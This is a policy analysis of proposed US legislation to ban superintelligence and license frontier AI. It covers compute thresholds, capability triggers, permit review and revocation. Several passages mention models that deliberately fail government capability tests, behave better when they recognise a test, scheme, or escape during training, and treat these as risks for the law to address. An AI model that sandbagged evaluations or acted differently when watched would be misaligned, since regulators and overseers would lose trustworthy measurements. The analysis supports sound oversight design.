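The best reply to the main objection is that the ban is deliberately broad enough to cover present models. A ban that began only at superintelligence might come too late to work. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted Casar as saying that in four years AI had gone from the first ChatGPT to "models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled." GovAI gives another reason to start with the research trait. Once AI can do AI research, developers can run many copies at once and use them to build better successors, which could compress years of progress into months or less. If Congress waited until superintelligence was close, it might not have time to pass a law.

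This reply justifies a margin, most defensibly for research automation, but it does not justify including every trait on the list. The precursor ban also conflicts with another part of the bill. S. 5493 would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and later let companies build and sell such systems under a charter from the new department. But any modern language model trained at that scale can deceive a human on request, so the precursor ban, read literally, would leave the department almost no systems to charter.

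Courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, so a judge would probably look for a narrower meaning of "deceive" or "automate", but nobody could know in advance which one. If Congress intends to shut down present models, it should say so and set a date by which companies must delete them or hand them over. Otherwise, it should define the traits narrowly enough to exclude present models.

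### Four ways to draw the line

S. 5493 uses a general capability standard for superintelligence and a list of traits for precursors. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would ban the process of recursive self-improvement. A statute could also set a compute ceiling, a limit on training compute that applies even to license holders.

| Line | Evidence of a violation | Can anyone measure it before the system exists? | Harmless work it would catch |
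|---|---|---|---|
| General capability standard | Test results compared with a defined group of people on an agreed set of tasks | No, only forecast it | A broadly skilled assistant for medicine or engineering that stays under control |
| List of traits | A test of each ability, or records of an incident | No, but testers can examine partly trained versions | Bluffing game programs, security-testing tools, software that updates itself |
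| Ban on a process | Code histories, logs of AI agents, staff testimony | Yes, because the conduct comes before the result | AI coding help, automatic tuning of training settings, AI-assisted safety research |
| Compute ceiling | Chip counts, electricity use, training logs | Yes, by arithmetic | Large scientific models, and large models that turn out to be mediocre |

The general standard comes closest to describing what the sponsors fear, so developers would find it hard to evade by changing technical methods. Violations of it would also be the hardest to prove. At trial, each side's experts would use different tests, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the government's. Because nobody can measure a model's general ability until the model exists, the standard cannot by itself prevent the first violation. It would work better as a statement of the law's purpose, which courts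 could use to interpret narrower provisions, than as the main criminal offense.

A trait is easier to prove because testers can examine one ability at a time. They can also test a model at intervals during training and stop training before the ability is fully developed. But a list can miss a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, and it treats harmless uses of a listed ability like dangerous ones. For example, a program that finds security holes so they can be fixed needs much the same skill as one that exploits them. ControlAI's plan for an American regulator also has such a list, and the group has drafted a bill against superintelligence for the UK Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

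Drafters can reduce the overlap with harmless work by describing an event instead of an ability. S. 2938 does this in its definition of an "adverse AI incident", which Congress Docket summarizes as including loss of control, scheming and attempts at either. An event is much easier to prove than an ability because it has a date, a log and often a victim, but it may also be the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent.

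Under a process ban, inspectors would look at the laboratory instead of the model. They could ask who chose the experiments, who wrote the training code and who approved the results. Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests that a company can estimate how much of its research AI does, although the company decides what counts as research and supervision. If the law capped AI's share at, say, 50%, a developer could stay under the cap by having an employee click "approve" on each of a thousand decisions a day. A better rule would require a person to understand and authorize certain major steps, such as starting a large training run or changing how a model learns. That would permit coding assistants but keep AI from designing and training its own successor with nobody in charge.

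A process ban would also restrict some work that makes AI safer. Researchers use AI to test other models for dangerous behavior and to develop better training methods, which may also make models more capable. An exemption for safety research would need to limit what researchers could do with the results, or companies would relabel their ordinary research as safety research.

A compute ceiling is the only one of these lines that an inspector could check without understanding the model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector who counts the chips on the first day can estimate when to return. Compute thresholds also suit licensing, where a developer who crosses one only has to apply for a license.

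A compute ceiling is cruder as an outright ban, because it forbids a huge weather model but allows a small model that is dangerous. It also weakens with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would produce what once took 10²⁶. Congress could let an agency lower the number. S. 2938 has a version of this mechanism, under which the Energy Secretary could redefine an advanced system by rule, but only with congressional approval. Requiring approval protects companies from a sudden change, but it also delays updates in a field where a year is a long time.

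The four lines work better together. Inspectors can check compliance with a ceiling before training starts, a process rule governs what happens inside the company, and criminal penalties can be tied to tested traits. The general standard then covers systems that the other three miss.

### A testable version of the research trait

A criminal law must be clear enough to give people fair notice of what it forbids. "Greatly accelerate" does not do this, since it names neither an amount nor a starting point. A testable version of the trait might read:

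> A system has a prohibited capacity to automate AI research if, in a test by the Department, it completes at least half of a confidential set of research tasks with no human help after the initial instructions. The set must contain at least 100 tasks, each of which took qualified researchers an average of at least 20 working days without AI. Testers may give the system any tool available to its developer, and may retrain it using up to 1 percent of its original training compute. A person who receives written notice of the result may not develop, use, transfer or fund the system, and may possess it only as the Department directs.

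The tasks are confidential so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. The limit on retraining replaces the word "easily". For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, testers could use 10²⁴, or about 28 hours on the ten thousand chips in the earlier example. The notice requirement protects a developer who discovers the capacity in good faith, and lets the department direct how the developer keeps or destroys the model.

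Congress would have to debate the numbers, because they determine which models the law covers. OpenAI's systems already complete tasks that take employees days, so a threshold of two working days would probably outlaw products now in use. A twenty-day threshold would allow more capable models, but new models may soon exceed it, given how fast Anthropic's figure rose. The draft states the threshold explicitly, whereas the phrase "greatly accelerate" would leave it to a prosecutor.

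A model might deliberately fail the test, so testers would need access to its weights and training records as well as its answers. A system could also pass without being able to improve itself unaided, because completing assigned tasks is easier than deciding which research is worth doing. Under the notice rule, a developer could build a system well past the line and avoid any penalty under this clause by stopping when told. The statute would therefore need to require developers to submit models for testing during training, and to pause at a lower score, perhaps a quarter of the tasks, until the department has examined the model.

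## Which developers and models would need a license

A ban on superintelligence would cover everyone, but a license requirement needs a trigger that determines who must apply for a license. The trigger has to take effect before training, because an agency that first learns of a model afterward cannot stop anyone from building it. It also has to exclude the thousands of companies and universities whose AI work could not plausibly lead to superintelligence. Drafters have tried triggers based on training compute, money, tested ability and the size of a developer's whole AI business.

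### Training compute

Most American drafts set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, and it lapsed with the last Congress. California adopted the same number in its 2025 frontier law, SB 53, the first American legislation with a minimum compute threshold according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The pause in S. 5493 would begin lower, at 10²⁵ operations, the level above which regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*.

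No experiment shows that danger begins at any of these numbers. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose 10²⁶ as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

A developer can estimate the compute of an ordinary language model before training it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

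Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the licensing threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would not need a license.

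Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 5 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion for each token would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the same text. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate operations, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. An American agency should ask for both, since a developer that understated its tokens would still have to explain its chip use.

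The law also has to specify when the duty to hold a license begins. If a license is required only for a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer can lawfully complete nearly the whole training run without one. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by covering people who have started a run. A licensing statute should cover anyone who starts a run that they expect, or reasonably should expect, to exceed the threshold.

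### How the same ability gets cheaper

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient architectures may make compute thresholds unsustainable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the ability of the model in the example would become cheaper as follows:

| Time after the original run | Operations needed for the same ability |
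|---|---|
| At the start | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |
| One year | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Three years | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

Because the example is only 2 percent over the line, the same ability would fall below it in about a week. An ability that first took 10²⁷ operations would stay above the line for about 27 months. Both estimates use data from a period when people did almost all AI research. If AI systems raised the gain to tenfold a year, that 27 months would fall to 12.

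### What counts as training

The formula covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that this and other late training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from about 1 percent, and many observers expected the share to rise. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations on text and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, but the formula would count only the text training and place the model below it.

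The FRONTIER Act counts both stages. It leaves open other questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, such as whether to count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or to count a failed experiment that added nothing to the model. They also ask whether a successor should need a license if it was trained with far less compute thanks to a new design that a licensed model helped to discover.

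Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, lowers the operation count much further. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1 percent of the threshold, but the model may acquire much of the large model's ability. A statute could add the large model's compute to the small one's, but then a student who trained a toy model on a chatbot's answers might need a license. New York's legislature passed a narrower rule in its RAISE Act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the bill's two definitions of a frontier model. One requires more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, and the other is for distilled models.

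Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computing power on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Dozens of small models working together pose the same problem. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires developers to consider in their testing whether a model could become more dangerous when run with more computing resources. A federal agency could test each model with the most computing power that its developer or any customer could give it.

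Finally, companies can divide a model's training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. The model has then received 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, although neither company has performed 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would cover this case because it adds later modifications to the original run. Read literally, however, it might also treat someone as a frontier developer for downloading a model already above the threshold and fine-tuning it on a single computer.

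SB 1047 had a better rule for fine-tuning. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), the bill would have covered fine-tuning only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. A federal statute could add up all the compute in a model but require a license only from those who contribute a substantial share. It should also treat companies that coordinate their contributions as one developer.

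### Cost and revenue

Thresholds based on money do more to protect small companies. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced to require shutdown controls, would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost over $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. Using the market price stops a company that owns its chips from counting only its electricity bill. The bill would also cover only companies that had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year and that offer it to third parties through an online service or something similar.

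Those conditions make sense for a law about switching off widely used products, but they would be a poor way to decide who needs a license to train a model. A company that used its model only internally would be exempt no matter how powerful the model was, and a newly released model may have earned nothing in the previous year.

The FRONTIER Act's tier for large developers has a similar gap. It requires $50 million in revenue as well as heavy spending, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no revenue would not qualify. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft behind the bill set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. Lowering it brought in more companies, but not those without revenue.

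A cost threshold also allows more computation without a license as prices fall. If a chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the price halves, the same money buys 3.6 × 10²⁶, and some runs that used to need a license no longer do. SB 1047's sponsors added a cost test to keep the bill from covering more and more ordinary models as compute became cheaper. In a superintelligence statute, allowing more unlicensed computation would be dangerous, because better methods would also be making each operation more productive.

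### Tested capability

A capability trigger would track the danger more closely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, an early version of SB 1047 covered any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how its developer trained it. This wording would have covered the cheaper successors in the table above.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make two objections to license triggers based on a model's abilities. The first is that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The second is that developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that would bring them under the law. For example, a company could avoid learning that it needs a license by not testing its model for hacking skills.

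The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would have made testing compulsory, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the act. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁴ operations, the second of the act's four levels of concern, would have had to register a training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, they would have had to stop training, and the model would have moved up to the level that requires permits.

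Compulsory tests largely answer the objection about incentives, but monthly tests are too infrequent. A developer with a hundred thousand of the chips in the earlier example could take a model from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, and so finish the run between two tests. A better rule would require a test each time the total compute doubles, or six tests between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

### The developer as a whole

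Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole institution because a lapse in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous.

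This approach covers dangers that depend little on any one model's size. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Legislators could also track company budgets more easily than training methods. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a new agency to supervise closely. The Center for AI Policy (2025) moved in the same direction with its second model act, which exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

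The weakness of this approach for a superintelligence statute is that it could miss a cheap breakthrough. If training costs fell as fast as the compute in the table, a $1 billion training run would cost about $44 million three years later. A small company, or a group that stole the method, could then build the same model without a license. The sample wording also depends on whether the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to a typical person's, which invites disputes about purpose.

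Companies can hide spending by changing how they record a purchase. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts AI spending whether the company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that different AI policies need different coverage criteria. The same is true of different duties within one statute. A company that spends over $1 billion a year could need a license for its security and internal research. Any developer, whatever its size, could need one for a training run above the compute threshold, and developers of smaller models could face compulsory tests. The statute should join these triggers with "or", because joining them with "and", as the Kill Switch Act does with its conditions, would exempt a company that avoids just one.

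### Keeping the thresholds current

One critic of the 2024 model act argued that its compute thresholds would at first cover many models that nobody had meant to regulate, and might later cover none, because the most dangerous models would need less compute. The act's drafters replied that it expressly lets the agency's head change any technical threshold by rule, including in response to better algorithms. The act does grant this power, but it helps only if the agency adjusts the thresholds quickly and in the right direction.

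Whether thresholds should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, although officials would have to take algorithmic efficiency into account. Raising the compute threshold as training runs get bigger keeps the law focused on a few leading companies. A superintelligence statute needs a threshold that can fall, because a model that can automate AI research is no safer when a hundred companies can afford to build it. The model act required the agency to review its thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz reasonably thought the agency should also have to relax any that were no longer necessary.

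| Method of revision | Where drafters have used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | AI Kill Switch Act, every year; EU AI Act, when necessary; FRONTIER Act, upward only | Slow, and open to pressure from industry |
| Automatic indexing | SB 1047's $100 million cost test, adjusted for inflation from 2027 | The formula may stop matching reality |
| Act of Congress | S. 2938, to approve a new definition; S. 5616, after recommendations at least every two years | Congress may never vote |

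Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could in effect only propose a new definition. An agency rule is faster but still slow for this field. The FRONTIER Act delays any change for at least 180 days after the final rule. If a rule lowering a compute threshold had to wait that long, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 40 percent in that time, at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

Automatic indexing avoids the delay. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and halved every eight months would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four. By then it might cover many harmless models, and there is no formula for identifying them.

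The licensing threshold should probably fall automatically, but the agency should be able to stop or partly reverse the fall if it publishes evidence that the affected models are safe. Congress could also set a minimum for the threshold that only a new law could lower. If the agency did nothing, the statute would still cover the dangerous models, and companies that wanted a higher threshold would have a reason to supply the evidence.

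### Finding unlicensed runs

To find developers who should have applied for a license but did not, the agency needs information about hardware, because a large training run takes thousands of specialized chips. S. 5616 would have required owners to report the location of any data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a site could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. A site with nine-tenths of that capacity would not have had to report, yet even at 40 percent of its maximum speed it could perform as many operations in about a month.

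Drafters can calculate a better reporting threshold from the training threshold. A site that takes a year to perform 10²⁶ operations must average about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If it runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, that maximum is about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. This is less than a tenth of the figure in S. 5616 and eighty times ControlAI's figure of 10¹⁷. The reporting threshold has to fall whenever the training threshold does.

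The location of a data center does not reveal who is using it or for what. S. 5616 would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to record, for foreign customers only, the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer would use the product. Those records would help against smuggling and foreign espionage, but they would not expose an American company training an unlicensed model in the United States, so a domestic licensing law would have to extend the checks to domestic customers. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for certain customers.

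A developer could still rent a quarter of the compute from each of four cloud companies, none of which would see a run above the threshold. The agency would have to collect the companies' reports and match customers by ultimate owner. It would also need records of how the chips were used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one to answer users' questions.

Training spread over many small sites would be harder to find. One reader of the 2024 model act worried that new methods might let people train a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place. Mowshowitz shared the concern but expected such training to remain inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for some time. If that changes, such runs will not appear in data-center reports, and the agency will depend more on chip sales records and whistleblowers.

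## How a permit would be applied for, granted and revoked

A developer that crosses a licensing trigger needs approval to go ahead. Most of the congressional bills leave an agency to design the approval process. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, the first of the Center for AI Policy's two model acts, sets it out in the most detail. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, argued in its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk on their own.

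### Four levels of concern

Section 3 of the act sorts AI systems into four levels by the danger they pose. Low-concern systems, initially defined as those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, need no permission. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring an ability that could pose "major security risks", such as speeding up the development of biological weapons. A high-concern system already has such an ability, or is so close to the frontier that nobody fully understands its dangers. The act gives the new agency a year to define the fourth level, extremely high concern.

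Under section 7, the developer of a medium-concern system registers a training plan and then runs the monthly tests. The plan covers who is training the system, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. It must also include the system's final benchmark scores, and Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for these before training starts. The requirement makes sense only as a request for a forecast, which would be useful for identifying models that score much higher than their developers expected.

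A high-concern system needs four separate permits under section 8.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency considers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of chips | Customer checks, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | Intended abilities and why they are safe, predictions, compute budget, plans for surprises |
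| Model weights | One set of weights | Who the customers are, protection against theft, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version, for a specified group of users | Evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended, shutdown plans, risk of catastrophe |

The developer must apply again after any substantial change to the chips, the model or its users. Mowshowitz worries that the word "features" in the training permit might cover something as trivial as a new button. A grandfather clause exempts existing systems, which would be hard to defend in a superintelligence statute because the agency would never have examined the most capable models that existed at enactment.

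### One training run from application to decision

Suppose a developer wants to train a high-concern model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Training will take about 69 days. The developer applies for the hardware, training and weights permits at the same time. The weights permit covers one set of weights, but training changes the weights at every step, so drafters could make the permit cover every version of the weights from the same run.

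The training application is the hardest to write. Under Section 8(i), the developer must state the greatest abilities it intends the system to have, explain why they would be safe, and give a theory that predicts how they will develop. It must also protect against the model escaping during training and plan what to do, up to a full halt, if the theory turns out wrong. For example, the developer might use a test of 100 research tasks that each took people about a month, and predict that the model will complete 10 of them halfway through training and 20 at the end. It would promise to stop and notify the agency if the model got more than five tasks ahead of the prediction.

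Under section 10, three randomly chosen "AI Judges", who are human officials, review the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. The conditions can include outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on compute use, and insurance. For example, the judges could approve the run on condition that an outside auditor tests the model halfway through.

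On day 35 the auditor finds that the model completes 27 tasks instead of 10. Training stops, as the developer's plan requires. The act requires a new permit for features that the first one did not include, and an unexpected ability to do research would probably count. The developer therefore files a revised application, and a new panel has another 60 days to decide. If the panel refuses, section 11 lets the developer appeal to a standing board, which can consider the matter from scratch, and then to the courts. If the panel approves, the run ends 34 days later. The developer can apply for a deployment permit only after the run ends, because that permit covers the final version of the model.

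Without the surprise, the developer would wait up to 60 days to start training, train for 69 days, and wait up to 60 more days to deploy, or about six months in all. The second review adds two months.

### How the judges would decide

Section 8(e) requires the agency to write rules for scoring applications and to decide what an application needs to be approved. Section 8(f) lists general factors, including the applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting incidents, its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models can do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

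Mowshowitz supports much of the act and calls the criteria a great start, but objects to adding up the scores. Suppose the agency gave ten factors 10 points each and required 70 to pass. A developer with 8 points on nine factors and none for keeping the model from escaping would pass with 72. Mowshowitz would turn more of the criteria into fixed requirements, so that a company knows what it must do before it spends heavily on a model it may not be allowed to release.

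Mowshowitz concedes that a company with good lawyers can satisfy fixed requirements on paper, so rules that leave no room for judgment have to be much stricter overall. Officials with discretion can ask whether a developer is acting in good faith, but they can also turn down a company because they dislike its owner. Mowshowitz thinks the reputation factor could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit.

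As a reasonable compromise, Congress could set fixed minimums for security, containment and shutdown, let officials use their judgment above those minimums, and require them to give written reasons for every refusal. Congress could also replace "reputation" with the applicant's record of violations, which officials can document and courts can check.

The random panels create a different problem if a developer can resubmit a rejected application, because each new panel is another chance for a wrong approval. Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority, and each judge independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run. A panel then approves the run about 10 percent of the time. If the developer can resubmit the same application twice, each time to a new panel, the chance that at least one of the three panels approves it is about 28 percent.

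Mowshowitz says the act gives companies several chances to win, as criminal procedure does for defendants, even though wrongly approving a permit is a worse mistake than wrongly refusing one. Jules Robins, whom he quotes, liked that the act gives a second official legal standing to object when the agency's head is not cautious enough. Sending every resubmitted application back to the panel that refused it would also help.

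### The fast track and open weights

Section 8(d) offers a form of less than two pages for systems such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and search engines. The form would spare many harmless businesses a lot of paperwork. But the list sorts systems by what people use them for, and Mowshowitz argues that the decision should mostly depend on what a system can do. Robins points out that a powerful model built for a narrow task may develop broad abilities because they help with that task. Predicting supply and demand well, for instance, might require understanding much of the world. The short form in a superintelligence statute should therefore include a test result showing that the system can do little outside its field.

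Section 8(k) sets separate rules for developers who publish their weights. The agency would have to consider both the benefits of open development and the difficulty of withdrawing a published model, and could not refuse such applications automatically. Mowshowitz argues that this cannot be reconciled with the deployment criteria. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent dangerous modifications or shut the model down, and anybody can retrain it to misbehave. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model fails five of the eight criteria, so a high-concern open model would have to be illegal.

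If Congress accepts the criteria, the statute should probably say that no permits will be granted, instead of inviting applications that a careful panel would have to reject.

### Revoking a permit

Testers may discover a forbidden ability in a model months after its developer honestly reported none, so the agency must be able to revoke a permit. The Atomic Energy Act offers useful wording in 42 U.S.C. § 2236, which lets the NRC revoke a license for a material false statement, for a violation of its terms, or because of newly revealed conditions that would have justified refusing the license. An AI statute needs the last ground most, because it applies even if the developer did nothing wrong.

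The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts revocation proceedings, unless the violation is willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A developer that files a report late should get that chance. If a model is approaching the prohibited threshold, the agency should use the safety exception or an emergency order to stop training immediately.

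A company that loses its permit still has the model's weights, so the revocation order should specify what the company must do with them. For example, it could require the company to store them offline until any appeal is over and delete them if the revocation stands. If the company had to delete them immediately, it couldn't recover them after winning an appeal.

### What the 2025 act and S. 5493 do differently

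Under the Responsible AI Act of 2025, as the Center for AI Policy describes it, independent auditors would have to certify that a frontier system has sufficient safeguards against catastrophic outcomes before the agency issued a deployment permit. The agency would review the audit and could demand further safeguards, so certification would not guarantee a permit. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's auditors, these auditors would not weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

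The 2025 act also exempts narrow AI with limited applications, which might have needed the short form under the 2024 act. It sets minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at data centers.

Auditors would help an agency that cannot hire enough experts. But Bullock's worry about auditors competing to be lenient also applies here if developers choose and pay them, so the agency should assign them. An audit before deployment comes after training, when a forbidden model may already exist. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the act as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, but the group offers to help congressional offices split off parts of it. A separate bill that included the auditors but not the agency's power to refuse a permit would be close to the FRONTIER Act.

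S. 5493 appears to require a company to hold the charter that Stan describes, file a plan before developing each model, and get approval before deploying it publicly. The bill leaves the details to the new department's rules.

Those rules would have to settle whether a developer must wait for the department's answer to its plan before it starts training. If a chartered company could start training as soon as it submitted a plan, the department's first real decision about the model would come after the model existed. The 2024 act is clearer because it requires a permit for training itself. Requiring approval only before public deployment also leaves the same gap for internal use as S. 2938, although the precursor ban would still apply.

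### How reactors and drugs get approved

The comparison with drug regulation is now common and has a slogan, "FDA for AI". *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed the idea after reports that the Trump administration planned to vet frontier models before their public release. The applicant carries the burden of proof in drug and nuclear law, as it would under the 2024 act, but the evidence is very different.

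| | New drug | Power reactor | High-concern AI under the 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | Adequate tests of safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | "Reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public | Whatever the agency's scoring rules require |
| Main evidence | Controlled clinical trials | Design calculations, component tests, accident analysis | Plans, forecasts and test results |
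| Time for a decision | Usually 8 to 12 months, after years of trials | Often years; a 2025 executive order called for at most 18 months | 60 days for each application |
| Cost to the applicant | A fee of more than $4 million, plus the trials | Hourly charges for NRC staff, plus the engineering | A fee the agency would set |

Nuclear approval can be very slow. NuScale, an American reactor company, applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. A similar wait for an AI model would amount to a ban, since the model would be obsolete long before regulators decided.

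Sixty days looks fast by comparison, but the judges deciding AI permits would have less reliable predictions to work from. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get when a pump fails, but nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate what a model will be able to do after another month of training. Drug regulators can't calculate the effects of a new drug either, so they let companies test it on a few people before giving it to thousands. The Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to object before the first human trial.

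An AI agency could copy this by licensing a run in stages. In the earlier example, the first permit might cover a tenth of the compute, or about a week of training, and the next would depend on the test results. The judges could then use measurements of the model as well as the developer's predictions. To avoid a 60-day wait at every stage, they could approve the whole schedule in advance and let the developer continue automatically if the results fall within the predicted range.

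### What an applicant near the forbidden line could show

Suppose the law forbids any system that can complete at least half of all research tasks of a certain kind, and a model completes 42 out of 100. If the agency treats those 100 tasks as a sample of all such tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The model's true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 52 percent, so its developer has not shown that it is below the 50 percent limit.

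The result then depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the true rate is below half, the score must be 40 or less. If the agency must show that the rate is above half, the score must be 60 or more. If the score is between 41 and 59, the side with the burden loses, so putting the burden on the applicant widens the ban in practice. A larger set of tasks would narrow this disputed range. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

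Showing that a capable model is safe is harder than showing that a model is not very capable. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a dangerous act, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a rate just under that, a model given a million similar tasks a day would still commit almost 300 dangerous acts a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a dangerous act. Even then, the results would be informative only if real use resembled the tests and the model did not behave better when it recognized a test.

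The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates where developers can model a risk, but warns that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large. For those risks, it advises working systematically through scenarios or sources of harm. This can reveal a missing safeguard, but it can't prove that every scenario has been considered.

Section 9 of the 2024 act shows what stronger evidence might look like. When setting requirements for deploying extremely high-concern systems, the agency would consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs show that it will reliably behave as intended. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself, or accelerate science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz expects the answer to all of these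 questions to be no for any system that belongs in this category, unless there is a breakthrough in proofs or architecture.

For a system just short of superintelligence, an honest applicant today could offer good evidence of what its model failed to do in tests, but much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in use. An agency that took the burden of proof seriously would usually have to refuse the permit. Section 9 would therefore in effect ban such systems until someone could meet the criteria. S. 5493's ban on superintelligence would stay in force even then.

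### Arbitrary power

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the 2024 act "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He pointed mainly to section 6, which covers how the agency makes rules. Federal law normally delays major rules for 60 days so that Congress can review them. Section 6 would let the agency skip the wait when a delay would pose a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue a similar one if it changed one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent.

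Mowshowitz defends the first provision because Congress could still disapprove the rule afterward, but he agrees with Chilson about the second and would delete it. He seems right on both. An agency that can reissue a rejected rule after changing one number has little reason to listen to Congress, and safety doesn't require giving it that power.

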